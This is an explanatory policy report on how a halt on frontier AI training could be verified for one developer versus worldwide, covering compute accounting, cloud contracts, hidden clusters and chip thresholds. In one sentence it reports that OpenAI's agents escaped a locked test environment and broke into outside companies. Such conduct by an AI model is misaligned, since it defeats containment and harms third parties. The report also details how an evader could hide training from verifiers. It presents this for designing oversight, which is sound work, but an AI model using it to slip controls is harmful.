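# Verifying a halt on AI training: one developer compared with the whole world

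## What a training halt is and what it means to verify one

A training halt is a stop on the training of new frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Proposals usually call for training to stop if tests show that a model has a specified dangerous capability, and to stay stopped until there is good reason to think it can safely resume. Verifying the halt means finding out whether training has stopped. The difficulty depends greatly on whether the halt applies only to the company whose model showed the capability or to every frontier developer in the world.

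### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A large AI model is a list of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets these weights. It begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. A frontier pre-training run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. Fine-tuning is a smaller adjustment using selected examples, for instance to teach a model to follow instructions or do legal work. Developers mix and repeat these stages, and the boundaries between them are loose.

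Inference means using a finished model to answer questions, without changing its weights. A company with a popular product runs inference around the clock for millions of people.

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so the same specialised chips can do either. The best-known is Nvidia's H100. Data centers, buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling, hold thousands of these chips, and an operator can switch a block of them from answering customers to training a model by loading different software. This is much of why verification is difficult, because a data center full of busy chips looks the same from outside whether it is serving customers, which a halt allows, or training a model, which would violate it.

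Reinforcement learning makes this worse because a model has to make its attempts before anything can score them, and making them is inference. A good part of such a training run therefore closely resembles serving customers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting and policy group AI Futures Project, suggests a blunt rule for enforcing a temporary pause, which would require companies to spend all their computing power on external inference, meaning inference for outside customers. The word "external" matters because inference that a company runs for itself may be part of a training run.

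Compute is the general name for the calculations that chips perform. It can be measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, or in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Suppose 10,000 H100s each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40 percent of the chip's rated peak, for 100 days. That comes to 24 million chip-hours, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousand of the same chips would need 1,000 days to do the same work. Whether a small group of hidden chips threatens a halt therefore depends on how long the halt lasts, so a verifier needs to know that as well as the number of chips.

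### One trigger, two scopes

The trigger is the measured capability level that starts a halt. Several company leaders have proposed similar rules. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). To turn these proposals into a working trigger, someone has to choose a test, set a score, and decide who runs the test.

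Once the trigger fires, the halt on frontier training can bind only the company whose model crossed the trigger (a single-developer halt) or every developer in every participating country (a worldwide halt).

Suppose a group of governments has agreed on a test of whether a model can carry out an entire AI research project without human help. In March, a new model from Developer A passes. Developers B and C are a few months behind.

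Under a single-developer halt, A stops training but keeps selling access to its existing models. B and C continue as before. The verifier has to check the chips that A owns or rents, and A's own records are a natural place to start. If B's next model passes the same test in July, B must stop too, and the verifier must watch both companies.

Under a worldwide halt, A's result in March requires every developer to stop training. The training run B has under way in April, which the narrower rule would allow, is a breach, and so is a run by a developer the verifier has never heard of. The verifier can't find that developer in any company's books, so it has to find out what AI chips exist and where they are before it can conclude anything about what they are doing.

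A halt on a single developer can follow from a conditional rule, even though the danger presumably doesn't depend on which company trains the model. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes unconditional pacing, which applies the same restriction throughout, from conditional pacing, which applies only while some condition holds, such as a capability threshold or the outcome of a risk assessment. Lifland notes that a conditional rule could bind one company and not another, or bind the same company one week and release it the next. A training run could therefore be legal one day and a breach the next, so the verifier needs dated evidence of what the chips did.

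A halt could also have a scope between these two. A government could halt every developer in its own country, or a group of allied countries could act together. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) lays out a path of widening scope, from commitments by a single company, to coordination among companies in democratic countries, to coordination with authoritarian governments. Comparing the two ends of the range is most useful because the verifier's work differs most between them.

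A worldwide halt made by agreement binds only the countries that join. If a country with many chips stays out, the verifier has no right to enter its data centers, and training could continue there however well inspections go elsewhere.

### What a verifier does

A verifier is a person or body that gathers evidence on whether someone is keeping a rule. It might be an auditing firm, a government agency or an international inspectorate. The evidence might come from company records, site visits, measurements of power use or software running on the chips. Deciding what to do about a breach is a separate job, usually done by whoever made the rule.

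The case for a verifier is that nobody has much reason to take a competitor's word. When Anthropic floated a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, it said that the leading developers would have to take part and that there would have to be a credible way to show they had slowed, Scientific American reported. The same article quoted Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who doubted that the company meant it. Such doubts are hard to answer with another statement, but records and inspections at least give the doubter something to examine.

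Lifland, who argues for audited reports on how companies use their compute, divides the verifier's work into two tasks. Auditors must confirm that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims, and that there is no other compute they can't see. Both tasks are necessary because a company could disguise a training run as work serving customers on chips the auditors already monitor, or it could train on an undeclared cluster.

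Either way, the result is a missed breach: training continues and the verifier reports that it has stopped. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the verifier accuses a developer that is keeping the rule. A sudden jump in power use, for example, might come from a forbidden training run or a product launch. Missed breaches rightly get most of the attention, because they allow the training that the halt is meant to prevent, but false alarms also do damage. An honest company may have to shut down a paying service while inspectors investigate. In a worldwide halt, the accused party may be a government, which can withdraw from the agreement after a few wrong accusations.

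With a given body of evidence, a verifier can miss fewer breaches only by falsely accusing more honest developers, and vice versa, because both errors depend on how much suspicion it requires before making an accusation. Reducing both takes better evidence, which generally requires deeper access to things that companies and governments prefer to keep secret.

The same check can produce a much larger share of false alarms when it covers the whole world than when it covers one developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check catches nine breaches in ten and wrongly flags one honest site in a hundred, and that exactly one site is in breach. A verifier who covers 20 sites can expect about 0.2 false alarms and 0.9 true ones per round, so more than four in five alarms are true. A verifier who covers 1,000 sites can expect about ten false alarms and the same 0.9 true ones, so only about one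 alarm in twelve is true. The check is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, most of the inspectors' follow-up visits will be to honest sites. A worldwide halt therefore needs better checks as well as more of them, or an easy way to sort alarms before anyone acts on them.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No halt of either scope is in force, but two companies have held back training on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's July statement that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the pre-training of its latest model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety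 progress fell short. ABC News reported him as saying that no particular incident had prompted the decision. These are the closest real cases to a single-developer halt, but they still differ considerably from one because no agreed trigger set them off and no law would have stopped either company from continuing to train.

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies released an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version of the page listed 1,171 signatories, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the count had passed 1,200 a day after publication. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may then need to buy time,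 but every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing the whole frontier don't exist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those technical and governance tools. They wanted the ability to slow down deliberately if necessary, rather than an immediate halt, and verification is a large part of that ability.

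Company leaders moved in the same direction in the autumn. On September 12 Amodei published the essay mentioned above, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had endorsed its direction, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Not all of this was support for a halt. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting model training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's position has a similar tension. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman give human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it outstrips people.

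Governments have done less. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay as having no new laws and no real enforcement, although the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills or drafts now before the US Congress would give the government power to block dangerous models.

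The hesitation comes from the worry that whoever stops will lose. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told an interviewer that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training while its competitors continued (quoted in Fortune, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the argument to countries in September, saying that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. ABC News also reported Amodei's estimate that each American company is usually at most a few months ahead of the next, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to twelve months.

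If that is right, a halt by a single developer could lose much of its protective value within months, as a rival that hasn't halted reaches the same capability. A worldwide halt would hold the rivals back too, but only if someone can count, watch and search for chips in every country that takes part. No published work seems to compare the two halts directly, so this report has to draw on research into compute audits, chip tracking and how arms treaties are verified. It compares what a verifier would have to do under each halt, and how much protection the extra work of a worldwide halt would add.

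## Turning each halt into claims that can be checked

Nobody can see directly that training has stopped. A verifier can find out smaller things, such as what a block of chips ran last Tuesday or whether a company paid for a cluster it didn't report, and has to build the conclusion out of those. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out how the pieces fit together. They started from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to establish whether a country's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. For AI chips, that comes to three claims:

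- The chips that an owner has declared did what the owner says they did, and the halt allows that work.
- The owner's reports cover every chip-hour at known sites.
- No hidden cluster exists, and no large collection of scattered chips, that could carry out a forbidden run.

If all three are true, no forbidden large-scale training can have happened. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean training on thousands of high-end chips for several months, in one building or in many. They don't promise to catch anything much smaller.

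Lifland's two auditing tasks cover disguised jobs and hidden clusters. The claim about chip-hours is there in case Developer A truthfully describes every job it reports but omits others, leaving a fifth of its chip-hours unexplained.

An evader needs only one of these tricks to work. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational evader will pick the route the verifier watches least well, so the chance of catching a breach is roughly the chance of catching it on that route. For example, if a verifier would catch 95 percent of false reports, 90 percent of unexplained chip-hours and 30 percent of hidden clusters (invented numbers), its overall detection rate would be about 30 percent, and more cameras in declared data centers wouldn't raise it. An evader might also split a run between unexplained hours and a hidden cluster, keeping each part too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest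 a safety margin against this, such as looking for anything over half the size that would matter.

### The same claims for one company and for the world

| Claim | Halt | What the verifier counts | Parties and jurisdictions | Access | What a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips did what their owner says | Single-developer | Jobs on chips the developer owns or rents | One developer and its cloud providers, mostly under one home government | Company logs, code and staff, which a regulator can demand | The halted company keeps training, as its rivals already do |
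| | Worldwide | Jobs on every large declared cluster | All large chip owners and users in every participating country | Whatever each government has agreed to show | One party pulls ahead while the others stand still |
| Reports cover all chip-hours at known sites | Single-developer | Hours on the developer's share of each site | The developer and the owners of the sites it uses | Meters and job records for that share, but not for other tenants | A run as big as the unexplained hours allow |
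| | Worldwide | Hours at all known AI sites, including those of firms that have never trained a frontier model | Every site owner in every participating country | Visits and measuring devices, with safeguards against spying | The same, except that an evader can pool hours from many sites |
| No hidden compute exists | Single-developer | Chips the developer uses through other names, partners or countries | The developer, its affiliates and anyone who might rent to it | Contracts, payments and staff interviews | A run as big as the secret contract allows |
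| | Worldwide | Every AI chip that could contribute to a forbidden run | All possible owners, including unidentified ones | Sales records, satellite images, intelligence, and inspections by consent | A run as big as the hidden stock allows, perhaps with a government behind it |

A missed breach does more damage under the worldwide halt. If A cheats on a single-developer halt, it joins B and C, which are already training legally. The breach is unfair only to the public and advances the frontier only a little. If A cheats on a worldwide halt, it is the only developer training, and everyone who stopped in good faith is worse off for having stopped. The worldwide verifier therefore needs a better chance of catching a breach, despite having weaker access.

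Verifying a single developer's halt still involves a search, because the company can rent chips from several cloud providers or have a partner run a job for it abroad. Cloud providers already keep billing records that show how many chip-hours each customer used, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates these records as usable now. But each provider's records cover only its own customers, and none cover chips that a company keeps on its own premises. A customer can also split its work across providers or jurisdictions so that no single bill looks suspicious.

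This search is bounded, because somebody at the company has to sign for the chips, pay for them and run jobs on them. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about an undeclared cluster. Besides AI researchers, they include construction and maintenance crews, chip and energy suppliers, and the staff who handle finance, procurement and contracts. In a single-developer halt, all of these people are connected to one named company, which gives the verifier a starting point that a worldwide verifier often lacks.

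So the two halts probably have different weak points. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements. They found that the search for hidden chips is the first to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because a small data center looks much like any other commercial building. They treat new chips separately from existing ones. If every new chip goes straight from the factory to a monitored site, the verifier needs to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

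For a single developer, the declared chips are more likely to be the trouble. There are fewer places to search, but a reinforcement learning run can still pass for a busy week of customer traffic. Power meters alone won't settle the matter, since on Nvidia's A100 chips an operator could hide computation worth at least 41 percent of a machine's declared capacity, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

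### What the halt forbids

"Frontier training" can mean several activities, and the verifier's job changes with each one that the halt covers.

A ban on pre-training alone is the easiest to check. The verifier looks for thousands of closely connected chips working on one job for weeks, and can ignore nearly everything else. But the ban would still let A use reinforcement learning to improve the model that crossed the trigger.

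Banning large reinforcement learning runs closes that gap but makes verification harder. The verifier has to look inside jobs that resemble ordinary inference to tell whether the model's attempts at tasks are used to update its weights. A strict ban also helps the verifier, because the model that A serves in June should have exactly the weights it had in March.

Fine-tuning is even harder to verify because it can use so little compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a worldwide halt, in which "training run" covers any process that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning. The draft bans training new models above 10²⁴ FLOP. For further training of existing models, the cap is 10²³ FLOP, since many of them will already have used more than 10²⁴ FLOP and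 people already have copies. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report. Sixteen H100s can reach that figure in about a week, so a worldwide ban on all fine-tuning would require inspectors to watch clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard. A single-developer halt could plausibly cover smaller runs, because the verifier can ask one company to log every training job it runs.

A halt spares the verifier some work. Baker and colleagues note that a rule against certain kinds of AI development doesn't require checking everything else the chips do. The verifier only has to establish which chips were not developing models, then examine the rest closely. For example, a cloud provider might classify the jobs, or an operator might lock chips into groups too small to be practical for training.

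However, the trigger fires when a model passes a test, and by then the model exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates the power to restrict training from the power to restrict inference for this reason. If somebody has already trained a dangerous system, controls on training come too late, and governments have to look at how people run it. In the earlier example, A's model can carry out a whole AI research project without human help. Under a halt that covers only training, A could stop its training runs and use a thousand copies of that model to develop better algorithms for when the halt ends.

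### Research that needs few chips

A halt could forbid this research too, but counting chips is a poor way to enforce that ban. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites work by Peter Barnett on the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s can do that much computation in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

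Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes more chips, which helps the verifier. Scher would therefore review training jobs on large monitored clusters for methods unknown before the halt. A secret project could still discover something on hidden chips, but it couldn't use the discovery on those clusters without revealing it to inspectors.

The rest of the work is mostly about people and code. Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms, some aimed at secret projects and others at organisations that have declared themselves. For declared organisations, Scher favours automatic screening, in which software reads the company's code and experiment logs and reports only whether it found forbidden research, so that inspectors needn't see trade secrets. The software must be hard to fool, and someone has to prove that it ran every time it should have. Another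 option is to place full-time auditors inside the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Against secret projects, Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

These methods depend on there being few people who can advance frontier AI, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that outlawing the research would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Automated research would weaken the whole approach, because once AI systems can do most of the work, a secret project needs chips but hardly any staff, which leaves few potential whistleblowers.

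Research restrictions are far easier to check at one company, which has one payroll and one body of code, but they also achieve less there, because A's researchers can resign and join B, and A can read whatever B and C publish. The strongest reason to restrict research under a single-developer halt is to keep A from using the model that crossed the trigger to do research, and monitoring A's internal inference would address that directly. Under a worldwide halt, researchers have no lawful rival to join, and the restriction also protects the size limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so if research continues, a limit that is safe today will soon be too high.

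### How much hidden compute is enough to matter

A verifier can't find every stray chip and doesn't need to. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem and chose to work with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the IAEA's figure for plutonium as 8 kilograms. The IAEA pairs this with a detection time, the longest that may pass between the diversion of a given amount and its discovery, according to glossary text from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

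The equivalent for a halt is its significant hidden compute, meaning the smallest amount of undeclared compute that could complete a forbidden run while the halt lasts. Eight kilograms of plutonium is the same threat whether the thief has a month or a year. For chips, the threshold depends on how long the halt lasts:

chips needed = run size in FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per chip per day × days available)

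An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. The table's figures for other run sizes and durations are calculated with the same formula, not taken from published estimates.

| Run size (FLOP) | H100s needed in 100 days | In one year | In two years |
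|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 79 | 40 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 790 | 400 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 7,900 | 4,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 79,000 | 40,000 |

There seems to be no firm public figure for the compute used in a frontier run in 2026. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten collected would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the top of that range can stand in for a current frontier run. A run of that size would take 290,000 H100s for 100 days, which would be very difficult to hide. But verification has to catch even the smallest run that the halt forbids, and with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, an evader needs only 290 H100s for the same 100 days.

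An earlier estimate is similar. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) assumes that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. At the chip speed used here, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The chip speed is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, compared with 40 in the table. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and run at half their rated peak speed. Under those assumptions, the 29,000 chips in the main example fall to about 12,000, and a cautious verifier would plan for the smaller number.

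Of the terms in the formula, the length of the halt probably differs most between the two scopes. A single-developer halt may be short, because rivals catch up within months. If it lasts 100 days and forbids runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier is looking for secret access to something like 12,000 to 29,000 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use, renting 29,000 of them for the whole halt would cost about $140 million. A frontier developer that spends billions on compute might manage to hide that among its legitimate bills.

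A worldwide halt might last for years. Over two years, 4,000 H100s would be enough for the run, and fewer would be needed at the faster speed. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest site satellites can reliably spot has about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a site with 4,000 could escape notice. An evader could also spread the chips across many sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers clusters of just 16 chips behind the electricity meters of larger businesses, and finds that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years would take more than a hundred such hosts. Each host adds people who know about the run, which helps the verifier somewhat.

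In normal times, a very long training run isn't worth starting, because a later run on better chips with better methods will overtake it. The same work gives the longest run worth starting as one divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. If the rates add up to 1, the limit is one year. A halt that slowed them to a total of 0.5 would extend the limit to two years, and an evader could then do the same training with half as many chips.

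Letting progress continue makes the verifier's job harder. With the threefold yearly gain in algorithms, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of a halt needs a third as much after one year and a ninth after two. A 100-day run would then need about 9,600 H100s after one year and 3,200 after two, down from 29,000. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that growth in the supply of compute also lets a secret project reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves other countries less time to respond. The verifier of a long halt would have to keep lowering its threshold and searching for smaller sites, whereas nuclear inspectors can use the same 8 kilograms year after year.

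## Finding all the compute one developer uses, including what it rents

Under a single-developer halt, the verifier must first list every AI chip the company can use. Inspecting only the company's own buildings would miss most of them, because frontier developers rent most of their chips, usually from several suppliers at once. The chips, the building and the power contract may each belong to another company.

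### One developer and its suppliers

Anthropic's compute contracts are well documented because a company that wants to sell shares to the US public has to describe its large contracts. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and had amended it at least twice by November 10. The November 10 version lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with some lasting until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

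Anthropic owns very little of the compute it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

Anthropic's main compute suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimum that Anthropic owes each. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes Anthropic's deals with SpaceX. It also describes a newer programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run data centers that Anthropic leases. The news outlet Forkast also reports a site in Norway.

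| Supplier | What it provides | Size of the commitment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud capacity, including Google's own TPU chips | At least $121.3 billion | Sean |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Amazon's own Trainium chips | At least $110.0 billion | Sean |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity | At least $44.9 billion | Sean |
| SpaceX | Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Forlini |
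| Anthropic Direct partners | Leased data centers | $125.2 billion in rent over five years | Forlini |
| Volta Infra, Norway | Nvidia chips on a 133-megawatt site | $10 billion over six years | Forkast |

The rows mix minimums, ceilings and rents, and some may overlap, so their sum would be misleading. The table also leaves out smaller firms that rent out AI chips. Converge Digest names Fluidstack and CoreWeave, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that a draft of the prospectus listed up to $86 billion with Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic uses at least four families of chip (TPUs, Trainium, Nvidia's and AMD's), so a verifier needs a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, to total its compute.

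A single row can involve several legal owners. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a reported deal of roughly $36 billion in which a company set up for the purpose would borrow money, buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, for sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The delivery papers for those chips would name that company, so a verifier who searched them for "Anthropic" would find nothing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that Google and the chip firm Broadcom make such debt cheaper by agreeing to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Guarantors like these are worth asking, because they have a good reason to know where the chips are.

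Public accounts help least with the biggest suppliers, Google and Amazon. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the two companies' filings include their deals with Anthropic only within much larger totals, so the verifier would need private records. SpaceX's prospectus, by contrast, lists a specific agreement at $1.25 billion a month.

Verification has to cover small contracts too. Anthropic's Norwegian contract is about 1 percent of its total commitments. If an H100 takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the contract's 133 megawatts could run about 95,000 of them. That is more than three times the 29,000 needed to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the contract's real computing capacity is probably higher.

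The list also goes out of date quickly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) includes a timeline of two SpaceX agreements, together worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, that can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic also bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, though some of that may be SpaceX's, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Renting chips for a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $140 million, under 3 percent of that quarter's short-term compute spending.

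### From a declaration to a checked list

The verifier would start with a declaration from the company, signed by an executive so that leaving something out is a false statement by a named person. For each site, it would list the address, the chip models and numbers, the owner of the chips, the dates of access, the account names and the party that pays for power. The declaration should reach back several months before the trigger, since a company that saw the trigger coming could have moved chips to a friendly partner. It should also cover compute that nobody bills for. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and an investor could in principle supply chips in return for shares.

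Each cloud provider then makes its own declaration without seeing the developer's, because a provider that saw those figures first could copy them to save work or change its own to match as a favor. The provider lists every account that belongs to the developer or its affiliates, the chips assigned to each, and the chip-hours used each day.

The verifier can investigate any disagreements between the two sets of declarations. Both sets could be wrong even if they agree, so the verifier also needs records that neither party wrote for verification.

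Invoices are the obvious records to check, but under many of these contracts they show how much compute the company could have used and give little evidence of how much it did use. Anthropic owes minimum payments to the three big cloud providers whether or not it uses the capacity, so a full invoice doesn't show whether the chips were busy or idle.

Power contracts limit how many chips a site can run, but the limit in H100-equivalents will rise each time the operator replaces the hardware. Some of Anthropic's power deals last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so one power contract can cover several generations of chips.

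Chip delivery records are better for counting, because the manufacturer knows how many chips it shipped and usually where. They don't show where a chip went afterwards. A later section covers tools for locating chips.

The developer itself may hold the most useful record. Anthropic has built what its prospectus calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which jobs run on which chips across its cloud providers. This software has to keep track of all the chips it assigns, whichever provider owns them. The verifier could compare the software's logs with the providers' chip-hours, day by day. The developer could edit the logs, but they would then have to match bills from several companies it doesn't control. Chips the developer never connected to the software wouldn't appear in the logs.

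### Who else might train for the company

After listing the developer's own chips, the verifier can look for chips the developer uses but other companies own. Subsidiaries are fairly easy to find because company registers and tax filings name them. Resellers are harder to find because they buy capacity in bulk from a cloud provider and rent it out again, so the provider's books show the reseller as the customer. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to US chips. A halted developer could use the same kind of intermediary.

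Partners and customers are even harder to check, because they have good reasons of their own to train models. Suppose a bank rents 10,000 chips and trains a model on its own data with A's help. This might be ordinary business, or it might be A's next model trained under the bank's name. The verifier can ask who paid for the chips, whose staff ran the job, and who may use the weights afterward. The last question is probably the most useful, since a secret run is of little use to A unless A gets the weights.

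The cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic and need compute for their own AI products. Under a halt that applied only to Anthropic, Google could still train a frontier model in the building next door, on the same type of chip. If Google then licensed the model to Anthropic, the halt would have achieved little, even though Anthropic had trained nothing. So the halt should cover training done for the developer as well as by it, and the verifier should check the developer's contracts for any right to receive new weights.

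Chips can also leave the list. A halted developer still owes its minimum payments, so it will want to rent out spare capacity if its contracts allow subletting. Renting it to B would be legal under this halt and would speed B up, while renting it to a start-up that A funds might be a disguised training run. The verifier needs the new user's name in either case, and shouldn't remove a chip from the list just because A has stopped paying for it.

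### What a cloud provider can see

A provider knows who opened an account and who pays for it, but it may not know who ultimately owns the customer unless a law requires it to ask. Its billing records show chip-hours, which machines the customer had, and when they were running.

It can also measure how much data moves between machines, which hints at what they are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange updates in a regular rhythm for weeks, and fairly little data goes outside. When chips serve customers, requests and answers flow in and out, rising and falling with the working day. Traffic is only a hint, partly because reinforcement learning includes so much inference.

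The provider normally doesn't see the customer's code, training data or weights. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, partly for privacy, although they have the technical means to. Encryption can remove some of those means. The provider sees even less when a customer rents whole machines and installs its own software, and the landlord of a leased building may see only power, cooling and people coming and going.

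A provider can therefore give good evidence of how much compute a developer had, but not of what the developer used it for. Finding that out requires the workload audits that the next section describes.

Providers also have a stake in the outcome. Each of Anthropic's three main cloud providers is both an investor that would like the company to prosper and a competitor that would like it to stay halted. It's hard to guess which interest would win. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and use that insight to plan their own. The verifier should collect each provider's records separately and show them to no other provider, or companies will resist verification for commercial reasons unrelated to the halt.

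### Work split across several providers

Suppose providers must report any customer who uses more than 5,000 H100-equivalents, and a developer rents 4,000 from each of eight providers. No provider files a report, even though the developer has 32,000 in total. Tan lists other ways to obscure compute use, such as shell companies that hide the real owner and private networks that hide a user's location.

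Splitting a training run across sites usually makes it less efficient and harder to manage, because chips in different places exchange data more slowly than chips in one hall. A developer could lose less efficiency by dividing the work by function, with some sites producing attempts at reinforcement learning tasks and others updating the weights.

The remedy is pooled reporting, in which all providers send their large-customer records to one body that groups the accounts by ultimate owner and applies the threshold to each owner's total. For this to work, the reporting floor must be far below the amount of compute that worries the verifier. With a floor of 500 H100-equivalents, all eight contracts in the example would be reported, and an evader would need about 60 providers or false identities to reach 29,000 while staying under the floor.

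The body doing the pooling can also look for other links, such as a shared payer, the same administrator on two accounts, or jobs at different providers that start and stop together. Some matches will be innocent, because two unrelated start-ups may share a reseller or an investor, so the verifier should ask about a match before accusing anyone. Under a single-developer halt these questions are narrow, because the verifier only has to decide whether an account is connected to A and doesn't need to know what other customers are doing.

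### What the law requires in December 2026

US law has no pooled register of this kind that a verifier could consult. The closest thing is export control, which is aimed at China.

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could often rent the same chip abroad. Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal, legal at the time, that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. A B200 does a little more than twice the work of an H100, so the deal covered the equivalent of over 30,000 H100s, enough to complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days.

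The Commerce Department has now restricted such deals through an interim final rule, which is already in force while the department takes comments until January 19, 2027. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), made the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirms that it was published on November 19.

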